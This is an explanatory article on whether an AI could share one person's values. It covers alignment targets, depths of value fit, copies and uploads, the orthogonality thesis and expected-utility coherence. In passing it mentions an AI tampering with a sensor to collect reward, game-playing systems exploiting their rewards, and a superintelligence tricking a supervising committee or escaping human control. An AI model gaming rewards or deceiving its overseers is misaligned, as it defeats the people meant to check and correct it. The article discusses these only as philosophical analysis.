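# Can an AI be made to share one person's values? Designed minds, uploads and minds derived from humans

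## What would it mean for an AI to fit one person's values?

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make the goals of AI systems agree with what people care about. Much of this work concerns large groups, such as a product's users or all of humanity. A narrower problem is whether an artificial mind could agree with one person in her emotions as well as her moral opinions, and whether a working copy of her brain would do so if engineers could not design a mind that did. An AI's *fit* with a person is the degree to which its values agree with hers.

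Ruth, an invented person, eats meat most days, yet slaughter distresses her so much that she switches off the television when an abattoir appears. In a fire, she would carry out her young daughter before going back for two children she did not know. She owns a house that took her fifteen years to pay for.

### What counts as a value

An AI built to fit Ruth could be guided by her momentary wishes, her behaviour, or what she says she values. On Friday evening, for example, she wants a burger. Her receipts show a chicken every Thursday. She tells her friends, not very accurately, that she is practically a vegetarian.

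Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, mostly for the case of one person and one AI. The AI could follow the person's instructions, her intentions, or her revealed preferences, which are the preferences her choices display. It could also follow the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed, serve her objective interests, or act on her values. Gabriel finds problems with each. Following instructions literally can give her what she asked for but not what she wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Revealed preferences include ones that harm the person who has them, and people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of a person clicking on a link when the click neither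 benefits her nor reflects what she values.

Values underlie all of these signs. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences depend on how a person currently understands her options, and goals are often just strategies for pursuing a value. The paper defines values as the criteria a person uses to choose, excluding those she uses only because they lead to something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a value but a poor substitute for it. Ruth's preference for the free-range chicken over the cheaper one depends on her concern for the bird, her taste and how much money she has. A price rise could reverse that preference without changing any of her values.

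Ruth's values, then, are the things she cares about for their own sake. This is wider than Gabriel's usage, in which an AI aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. Ruth's love of her house is not a moral judgment, but an AI indifferent to houses would lack one of her values. The wider sense is less precise, and existing research does little to clarify it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define values, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that neither values nor preferences are necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

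### Four depths of fit

An AI can agree with Ruth in its actions, its judgements, its motives and emotions, or the conclusions it would reach after reflection. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next, deeper one.

*Fit in action* means that the AI does what Ruth would do. Suppose a household system has learned from five years of her shopping and her diary. It orders the chicken on Thursdays, and if the house catches fire it sends the rescue crew to her daughter's room first. But when asked whether killing the chicken matters, it infers from her receipts that the killing must not matter to her, because she has never gone without meat to prevent one. Ruth would deny this. And if the supermarket began to sell chicken grown from cells, at the same price and with the same taste, she would switch, while the system would have no reason to. Fit in action is therefore always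 relative to a range of situations. Agreement across every possible situation, including every conversation, would be a far stronger condition, and an AI that met it would also share most of her judgements.

*Fit in judgement* means that the AI reaches her verdicts. A second system holds that slaughter is bad, that eating meat is a forgivable weakness and that Ruth is right to save her daughter first from a fire. But it may hold these views the way a clerk knows the law of a foreign country. It might derive the verdict about the fire from a general rule that children do better when parents favour their own. If researchers refuted that rule, the system would change its verdict, but Ruth would not change hers, because it rests on her love for her daughter and never relied on the rule. The system would also disapprove of footage from an abattoir, but nothing in it would correspond to Ruth's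 distress.

*Fit in motive and emotion* closes that gap by giving the AI states that play the role love, appetite and distress play in Ruth, whether or not it feels them. It avoids the footage, and dinner both attracts and repels it. But it may still lack her way of settling the conflict. After a year of thinking about meat, Ruth might give it up, or she might decide that her distress was squeamishness. An AI with the same feelings but a stronger preference for consistency, or a thousand times as many hours to think, could reach a different conclusion.

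*Fit on reflection* means that the AI reaches the conclusions Ruth would reach with time, information and careful thought. It is close to Gabriel's informed preferences and has the same difficulty. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that a person can be well informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end. Reflection might leave Ruth a vegetarian, but it might equally confirm her view that her daughter comes before two strangers, or before twenty.

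An AI that fits a person's values at one depth may not fit them at another. If Ruth would give up meat after reflection, an AI that fits her reflective conclusions has a reason to refuse Thursday's meat order, and so fails to fit her present actions. Anyone who promises an AI with Ruth's values has to say whether they mean the values she acts on now or those she might reach after reflection.

### Sharing a value and serving it

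An AI can agree with a person at all four depths and still end up in a lawsuit with them. An exact copy of Ruth's mind, running on a computer and equipped with a robot body, would remember the fifteen years of payments and want to live in the house, as Ruth does. The two would be in conflict even though they have the same values, because there is only one house.

Under *sharing fit*, the AI wants for itself what the person wants for herself, as a copy of the person would. Under *serving fit*, the AI wants the person's wishes fulfilled but doesn't have those wishes for itself. An AI with serving fit wants Ruth to have the house but doesn't want one itself. The pseudonymous essayist Usul, in *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, writes that a perfect copy of him could work for his altruistic goals, perhaps better than he expects anyone else to, but would probably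 feel entitled to his possessions and resent the time his wife spent with him. A comment on *your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much* adds that the law would worsen the conflict, since the original would hold all the rights and the copy none, and both would know it.

Some alignment researchers define the problem as making an AI serve a person's values rather than hold them as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot can learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee too. The paper describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function, which only the human knows.

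In one of their examples, a human wants office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures her preference for paperclips over staples, so that *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to her. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. It does best for her by making 90 paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, 90 staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The robot has no preference for paperclips apart from its estimate of hers.

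Sharing and serving differ most for *indexical values*, which refer to whoever holds them. For example, a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem herself, and not just see it proved, won't be content if someone else proves it. A comment on the essay *Where do selfish values come from?* likens this self-reference to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in its storage to look. The same number leads to different data on a computer with different files. Similarly, if engineers copied Ruth's wish "I want to live in my house" unchanged into a new mind, "I" would refer to the new mind, and the result would be sharing fit. Replacing "I" with "Ruth" would produce serving fit.

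Unlike her value about the house, Ruth's distress at slaughter does not refer to herself. She and her copy both want fewer animals killed, and whatever satisfies one satisfies the other. Her values about her daughter are mixed, because she and her copy both want the girl safe but each wants to be the one who puts her to bed. An AI with a quite different origin, given only the words "my child comes before two strangers", would have no child to apply them to, or might apply them to the next version of itself.

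The same essay's discussion of selfish values includes a case that isolates the difficulty. A selfish person is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person prefers the second option, because both copies will be continuations of her. But the copy that makes the choice is also selfish, so it takes the one unit for itself. The copying preserved all her values, yet the copy acts against what she wanted. How far a real copy would behave this way depends on the person and on many other factors, which a later section covers.

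### One person or humanity

Economists have long studied a similar relation between people, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims may differ. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI and argues that a system is always aligned for someone and to some degree. Misalignment can come from the AI's objectives, from what the two sides don't know about each other, or from disagreement among many principals. If Ruth is the only principal, only the first two sources remain. LaCroix also holds that an artificial agent, unlike a human employee, has no inherent values of its own. That is a fair description of the robot with the paperclips, but a copy of Ruth would have values of its own, much as an employee does.

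In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish *direct* alignment, in which an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social* alignment, which accounts for the effects on larger groups. Serving fit with Ruth is direct alignment, which may not benefit her neighbours and may even harm them.

Several authors nevertheless regard the one-person problem as the clearer of the two. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, find alignment with a single stakeholder at least somewhat clear as a concept, and alignment with many considerably less so. Part of the reason is an old result about voting. Let three people rank three uses for an empty plot of land:

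| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Park | School | Clinic |
| Voter B | School | Clinic | Park |
| Voter C | Clinic | Park | School |

Two of the three voters prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. The majority's preferences are circular even though each voter's ranking is consistent, so an AI told to do what the group prefers has no best option. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will, and that even when they do, a majority's values can impose serious burdens on minorities. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, likewise accept that there is no single "humanity" to align with, but they do not conclude that each person should have an AI that shares their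 own values. Some advocates of brain emulation do draw that conclusion, because they regard "human values" as a fiction and alignment with one person as the only kind worth pursuing.

The contrast is probably less sharp than they suppose. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment presumes a sufficiently stable and identifiable set of intentions or values, and one person can fail that condition as well as a crowd can. *The self-unalignment problem* makes the related point that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it amounts to depends on the human as well as the machine. Ruth's own wants at dinner already conflict to some extent. Fit with her is better defined than fit with humanity mainly because we can consult a particular brain, with a particular history, when the answers conflict.

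### Three routes to a fit

The first route is design. A *designed mind* is an AI whose architecture and goals its makers choose or train rather than copy from a brain. The makers might write down Ruth's values, reward the system when it acts as she would wish, or use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and works out what reward would make that behaviour the best available. This route rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

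In imitation, engineers record what Ruth says and does in many circumstances, perhaps along with her brain activity, and train a model to predict her next word or action. They then let the model act on its predictions, so that in each new situation it does what it predicts Ruth would do. This method doesn't require anyone to state what her values are.

Emulation starts from her brain. A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain does. The running emulation of a particular person is an *upload*, and the biological person it came from is the *original*. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, places uploads somewhere between AIs and biological humans. Uploads and imitations are both *human-derived minds*, a class that includes any AI whose values are meant to come from human brains or behaviour, including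 a new design modelled on the brain in general.

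## Is a mind with a given person's values possible at all?

Ruth's own mind shows that a mind with her values is possible. The usual argument that a machine could have them too rests on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Final goals are the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent can be very intelligent without being wise or good.

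His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by admitting that the literal thesis is false. A brilliant agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay brilliant, so Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. His restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

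The complexity exclusion rules out only goals that are too complicated for a mind to hold and use. A whole person's values are complicated, but they pass this test. Ruth's brain holds hers, and she can consult them in the time it takes to switch off a television. Writing them down might be far harder, since they may have no description much shorter than a description of her brain, but the exclusion doesn't require that anyone be able to write them down.

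Fit on reflection comes closer to the limit. If the only way to learn what Ruth would conclude about meat is to simulate her year of thinking about it, an AI running at her speed needs a year for each check. A faster computer would shorten the wait, and the AI could act on an estimate in the meantime.

The exclusion about intelligence does apply to some ordinary human values. For example, a woman who wants to finish the crossword using only her own average intelligence has a value that refers to how intelligent she is. A human-level copy of her could hold that value, but a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that held it would have a reason to make itself less intelligent.

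### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong starts with agents that nobody could build. Any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards an agent when the world is as the goal requires. AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer can run, collects such rewards at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant, whatever the goal. If something like AIXI designed a smaller agent to promote the same goal in our world, and the design would work, then the smaller agent is possible even though its designer is not.

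Anyone who denies this has to hold that for some goal G there can be no efficient real-world algorithm that pursues it. Armstrong spells out what would follow:

- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to make such an algorithm.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and great knowledge of AI.
- No human or alien society could achieve G itself, however rich it was and however much it wanted to.
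- No course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient intelligence that pursued G.

If G stands for Ruth's values, the last of these is already false, because evolution and her upbringing produced Ruth. Someone could still object that Ruth is not an algorithm. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that several philosophers and scientists think no computer could reproduce human thought. He replies that if the brain is some other kind of physical mechanism, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same kind. So the objector has to deny that the brain is a mechanism, or that anyone could ever imitate it.

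The argument from AIXI is weaker evidence that a mind with Ruth's values is possible than the fact that Ruth exists. It needs a goal that someone can measure, and Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring one. An agent that earns reward whenever a sensor reports that Ruth's daughter is safe might do just as well by tampering with the sensor, without loving her daughter. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes game-playing systems that found exploits of this sort and collected reward by moving in circles indefinitely.

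### From human goals to human-level AI

The second step matters most for matching an AI's values to one person's. Armstrong calls it reasonable to assume that, if we can program an AI at all, we can build a human-level AI with a goal similar to any goal a human has. He says this follows immediately from the definition of a whole brain emulation. The emulation would share the person's values.

Armstrong's reasons are looser for other kinds of AI. He argues that evolution has already produced human-like agents once, that AI designs will probably resemble human minds because those are our only real model of general intelligence, and that human goals are the ones we understand best. His prediction about design has held up poorly, because today's leading systems are neural networks trained on data and rewards, not copies of a brain. Bostrom thinks that simple goals, such as counting the grains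 of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. The two agree that both kinds of mind are possible but disagree about which is easier to make.

Armstrong then points out how widely human goals vary. He lists religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists, "instinctive accountants" and people who eat parts of themselves. If even one human ever had a goal, he argues, we could build an AI with that goal. This makes the thesis more impressive as a claim about variety, but Ruth needs only one set of values from that range, with all of them present in the right proportions. An AI that loves her daughter and another that dreads slaughter don't together have Ruth's values unless something decides between them as she would. Armstrong suggests that several agents could negotiate a joint objective inside one algorithm, but the terms of that negotiation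 would have to be Ruth's too.

Some of Armstrong's other devices allow a wider range of goals but give a shallower fit. A person with a gun to her head will work hard at almost any task, so he proposes putting the gunman and the victim into a single AI. One part measures progress towards goal G, and punishes or erases the other part when progress is poor. The whole system pursues G. A system built this way around Ruth's values would carry her daughter out of the fire because it was afraid of being erased, so it would fit Ruth in action but not in motive. Armstrong expects that a human-like victim would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages adopt their captors' aims, but this is a guess, because nobody has made such a machine.

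He can accept such devices because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. That definition is enough for asking whether an AI is dangerous, but it leaves out most of what Ruth would look for in a mind that felt as she does.

### Keeping the values at higher intelligence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as directed evolution or an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He calls this limit *incompleteness* if no superintelligence people made could have goals from certain large categories, and *convergence* if every one they made would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human motives.

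He argues against convergence on the grounds that designers with a goal would try to protect it. A believer in convergence must therefore claim that, for the vast majority of goals, a superintelligence with that goal can exist and someone with that goal can build a superintelligence, yet every attempt to give it the goal fails, even when the builder foresees the problem. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it began to feed the hungry.

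The argument about designers is less decisive than it looks. If good reasoning led to convergence, a designer's wish to prevent it would make little difference, just as nobody could build a perfect mathematician who believed that seven was even. The argument does show that convergence needs a mechanism that works even when designers are determined to prevent it.

His argument from Oracles is stronger. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If a human-level AI with goal G could ask an Oracle about each of its options and choose the best, the two together would be a superintelligence with goal G. Similarly, an upload of Ruth and an Oracle would together be a superintelligent system with Ruth's values, although the upload could only weigh options that it thought to ask about and could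 understand. To reject this argument, a critic has to claim that nobody can build an Oracle, or that an Oracle would stop predicting consequences accurately when someone with the wrong goals tried to use it.

Armstrong's remaining devices are weaker. A committee of human-level AIs devoted to G could supervise a superintelligence, but he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. Someone could also promise to pay a superintelligence to pursue G for one day, switch it off before the payment was due, and start a fresh copy the next morning, but each copy would pursue G for the payment, without sharing Ruth's values.

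### Possible, buildable and likely

Armstrong's argument firmly establishes that a mind with Ruth's values is possible, in the sense that nothing in logic or physics rules it out. It gives some support to the claim that people could build such a mind with methods they could actually acquire, and hardly any to the claim that the methods they will in fact use are likely to produce one.

In an early draft posted online, *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that if humans can build human-level AI, "we can build them with any goal". The published abstract instead says "an extremely broad spectrum of goals", and he acknowledges in the published text that his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it likelier. For those agents he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals. Bostrom likewise notes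 that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Critics complain that people use the thesis to prove more than this, moving without new evidence from the claim that a hostile superintelligence could exist to the claim that a superintelligence would probably be hostile. Müller and Cannon (2021) find another gap in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals. But the premise that a superintelligence would escape human control, they argue, concerns general intelligence, which might include the ability to question those goals.

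*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids the first mistake by stating the thesis this way: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. On this reading, someone who hopes that AI will share her values can't count on intelligence alone to produce them, but those values wouldn't keep an AI from being intelligent if someone supplied them.

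A stronger version does concern difficulty. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, says that making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Similarly, a good planner who earned a million dollars each time one of Ruth's wishes came true could turn all her skill to fulfilling them, provided she could find out what they were. The planner would still want the money, so the example supports something nearer to serving fit than to sharing fit.

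A comment on the essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that the thesis is true in principle but false in practice, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier for people to build than others. This seems right, so Ruth's chances depend on the method. A good enough emulation of her would already have her values, while a team designing a mind would have to find a way to put them in.

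### Would a better reasoner give them up?

The oldest objection is that reason itself favours some values over others. As Chalmers describes the dispute, Hume thought reason could serve any end, while Immanuel Kant thought some values were more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and intelligence goes along with rationality, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Later systems might also reject the values of the systems that built them. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

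Bostrom replies that intelligence, as he defines it, requires less than rationality in Kant's sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and would use that skill to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

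Dung addresses a more exact version of the objection, which claims that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. The last claim is called *moral internalism*. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which is roughly the first claim, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who accepted or leaned towards both could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

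Dung's main reply grants internalism in its strongest form. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to act on any of them. An internalist would say that the professor is only using moral words, not making moral judgements. Internalism likewise doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is no comfort.

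People sometimes revise their deepest goals by thinking about them, and Dung allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. That matters more for an upload than for the systems he has in mind, because a copy of Ruth would reason as humans do and so might give up her values after thinking about them, as Ruth herself might.

If the Kantian is right, every sufficiently rational mind reaches the same morality. A superintelligent copy of Ruth might then decide that two strangers' children come before one's own child. The copy would no longer fit her present judgement, but it would still fit her on reflection, because she would reach the same conclusion if she reasoned as well as it did. Many of her other values could also stay the same, since two perfectly moral agents can disagree about houses and chicken.

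Two replies from 2026 argue in other ways against separating intelligence from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the separation highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This may be true of Ruth. If so, nobody could take her values out of her and attach them to an unrelated intellect, which would be a problem for designing a mind with her values. A copy of her whole brain would include both her values and her intelligence. Chalmers makes the compatible point that human minds do not obviously have separate compartments for goals and reasoning.

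The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It denies that a mind able to reflect on itself and improve itself should remain bound to a "semantically thin" goal left over from its training. Making paperclips is a thin goal, but Ruth's values are not thin, so the objection does not strictly apply to a mind that shares them. Such a mind would still face the selection pressure behind the objection, because among self-improving minds that compete with each other, the ones that care most about growing and surviving may outlast one that wants to put a child to bed. This argument is about which minds will last, so it does not show that a mind with Ruth's values is impossible.

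Many people find convergence natural even when all they know about a machine is that it is clever. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with about 3,900 participants. In one, participants read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, which experts had rated very high or very low in intelligence or in morality. Participants rated the intelligent ones as more moral. In another, a sudden increase in intelligence raised the AI's moral rating more than Tom's. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. The correlation could disappear if developers stopped that training.

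### A small target

Even if intelligence is compatible with any set of values, human values may be a tiny fraction of those possible. Bostrom compares the political theorist Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem to us about as different as two people can be, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI need not share even the concerns that an evolved alien might have, such as food, injury or its offspring.

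Suppose a mind needs the right setting on each of 1,000 yes-or-no features of its drives for a human upbringing to give it human morals. A designer who chose the settings at random would succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, or once in 10³⁰¹.

One obvious objection is that designers don't choose at random. Most of those combinations would not yield a working mind, and engineers start from things that already work. Upbringing may also shape values more than drives do. Societies have disagreed about slavery and about marriage between siblings, so the details of morality cannot all be in our genes, and a machine might learn them as a child does. But what a child learns depends on her drives. A baby cries when someone pinches her and not when someone bends a paperclip, and a mind with other drives could draw quite different lessons from the same parents. We don't know how much of the target the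 drives account for, and the figure of 1,000 is only an illustration.

The size of the target affects how likely designers are to hit it, but not whether a mind with those values could exist. Armstrong himself asks why, if designers miss the goal they aim at, anyone should expect their mistakes to converge on a few goals rather than scatter over many. Ruth's values in particular are a smaller target still, a single point within the human cluster. An emulation of Ruth would start at that point, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt what it inherited.

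### Extending a human mind or building another kind

Chalmers builds his advice around this difference. He uses *human-based AI* to mean an enhanced human or an emulation of one. Such an AI would probably have the same basic values as its human source, but other values could change with its circumstances. If Ruth values her own survival, her upload might come to care more about the survival of uploads than she does. Such differences would grow if engineers made many copies of her or adjusted the copies' values afterwards.

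Makers of any other kind of AI have to instil human values, and Chalmers describes two ways to do this. They could make the AI value the fulfilment of human wishes, which is close to serving fit, but the AI might then change our wishes into ones that are easier to fulfil. Or they could make the AI value the things we value, which is closer to sharing fit and might leave us competing with it for those things.

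He thinks there is a good case for human-based AI on grounds of human self-interest, because we would at least understand the minds we were dealing with. It would probably also inherit our faults, including desires that on reflection we would prefer not to have.

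## Do a person's values add up to a plan a rational agent could follow?

An emulation of Ruth would inherit her faults, including inconsistency. Armstrong's arguments treat a person's values as a goal G that a capable agent could pursue. If Ruth's values conflict too badly to amount to a goal, there is no G to give the agent, and it hardly matters that almost any G is compatible with high intelligence.

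The objection assumes that a rational agent pursues one consistent plan, meaning that a single ranking of outcomes accounts for everything it chooses. It also assumes that a human mind picked at random has no such plan. Any rational agent would therefore sooner or later choose differently from the person, so it could not fit her. The objection applies to serving fit as much as to sharing fit, because an AI that wants Ruth's wishes fulfilled also has to know which outcome she ranks higher.

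A commenter on Armstrong's draft goes further and doubts that people have goals at all in the strict sense. On this view, they have only habits of behaviour and vague values that they express in ordinary language. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that no machine could create a world that caters to incoherent preferences, so a very powerful machine whose goal was to satisfy human desires might do better by rewiring the humans.

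### The four axioms

Economists have an exact version of the first premise. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has *coherent preferences* if its preferences among lotteries obey four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
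- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance *p* of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Continuity is the least intuitive of these. When Ruth drives to the burger bar with her daughter in the back seat, she accepts a small risk to her daughter's life for the sake of a burger, though she would deny that she would accept any.

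In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows from the axioms. In the form given by Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an agent that obeys all four has a *utility function* u, which assigns a number to each outcome ω. The agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω in L. Each sum is an average utility weighted by probability, or *expected utility*. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The agent need not calculate anything, since the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. The converse also holds, so if Ruth breaks even one axiom, no utility function describes her.

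### Choices that no utility function explains

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that lead many people to break the independence axiom. Suppose someone draws one ticket from a hundred, and Ruth chooses between options 1a and 1b, then between 2a and 2b.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1a | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
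| Option 1b | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 2a | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 2b | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The common answers are 1a, because it makes her a millionaire for certain, and 2b, because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million dollars. If Ruth prefers 1a to 1b, then

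u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If she prefers 2b to 2a, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers she attaches to the money, so even an extreme dislike of risk would not reconcile them. As the table shows, this is because the options within each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums on 72 people, and 61% gave the contradictory answers. A mind picked at random would therefore quite likely fail this test.

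Ruth might defend herself by pointing to regret. Drawing ticket 1 would torment her if she had turned down a certain million, but she would barely mind if she had chosen 2b, so "nothing" is two different outcomes. Described this way, her choices are consistent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers the same move for another axiom and objects that if an agent may divide outcomes as finely as it likes, any behaviour counts as consistent. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same when reason requires indifference between them. That leaves open whether reason requires Ruth to ignore regret. If she cares about avoiding regret for its own sake, an AI that ignored it would lack one of her values.

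Preferences that run in a circle are harder to excuse. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is then back to the contract she started with but $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same exchanges again.

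Someone who knew the dean's scheme could escape it. Suppose, to simplify, that only the last exchange costs anything. She can foresee that if she accepted B she would go on to pay for A. She prefers C to paying for A, so she takes C and stops. Gustafsson therefore reverses the order of the offers. While she holds A, the dean first invites her to pay a small fee to keep it and end the negotiation. If she declines, he offers her B, and if she declines that, he offers her C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A to B, so she pays if the fee is small enough. Her foresight has led her to pay for A, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

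Ruth could have a similar circle of preferences when buying chicken. She prefers a free-range chicken at $12 to a barn-reared one at $10, because the bird's better life is worth two dollars to her. For the same reason, she prefers the barn-reared chicken to a caged one at $8. But four dollars more seems too much to pay, so she prefers the caged chicken to the free-range one.

### Must a capable agent be coherent?

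Many writers on AI have generalized from such cases. They argue that agents without coherent preferences give things up for nothing, that very capable agents would not do this, and that very capable agents will therefore maximize expected utility. If they are right, a very capable AI could not have preferences like Ruth's.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no one has proved the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses or exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in certain circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

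Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. The dollar probably makes no difference, in which case she has what he calls a *preferential gap*. She would still take one if forced to choose, but her choice wouldn't show that she values them equally.

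A gap can also cost her money. If she has the egg and a dollar, she might trade them for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that her preferences don't force her to make both trades. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar she gave up.

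He argues that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows in advance what offers are coming. Suppose it did, after she had turned down X and had to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so she must take Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options were therefore worse than X, so with foresight she would have kept X and never faced this choice.

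A critic in the discussion below the essay offered a theorem of the kind Thornley said did not exist. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip ever loses it money overall, its preferences cannot be circular. The critic acknowledged that pricing every move assumes the agent's preferences have no gaps. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much less than establishing a utility function. The critic granted this and mainly objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd.

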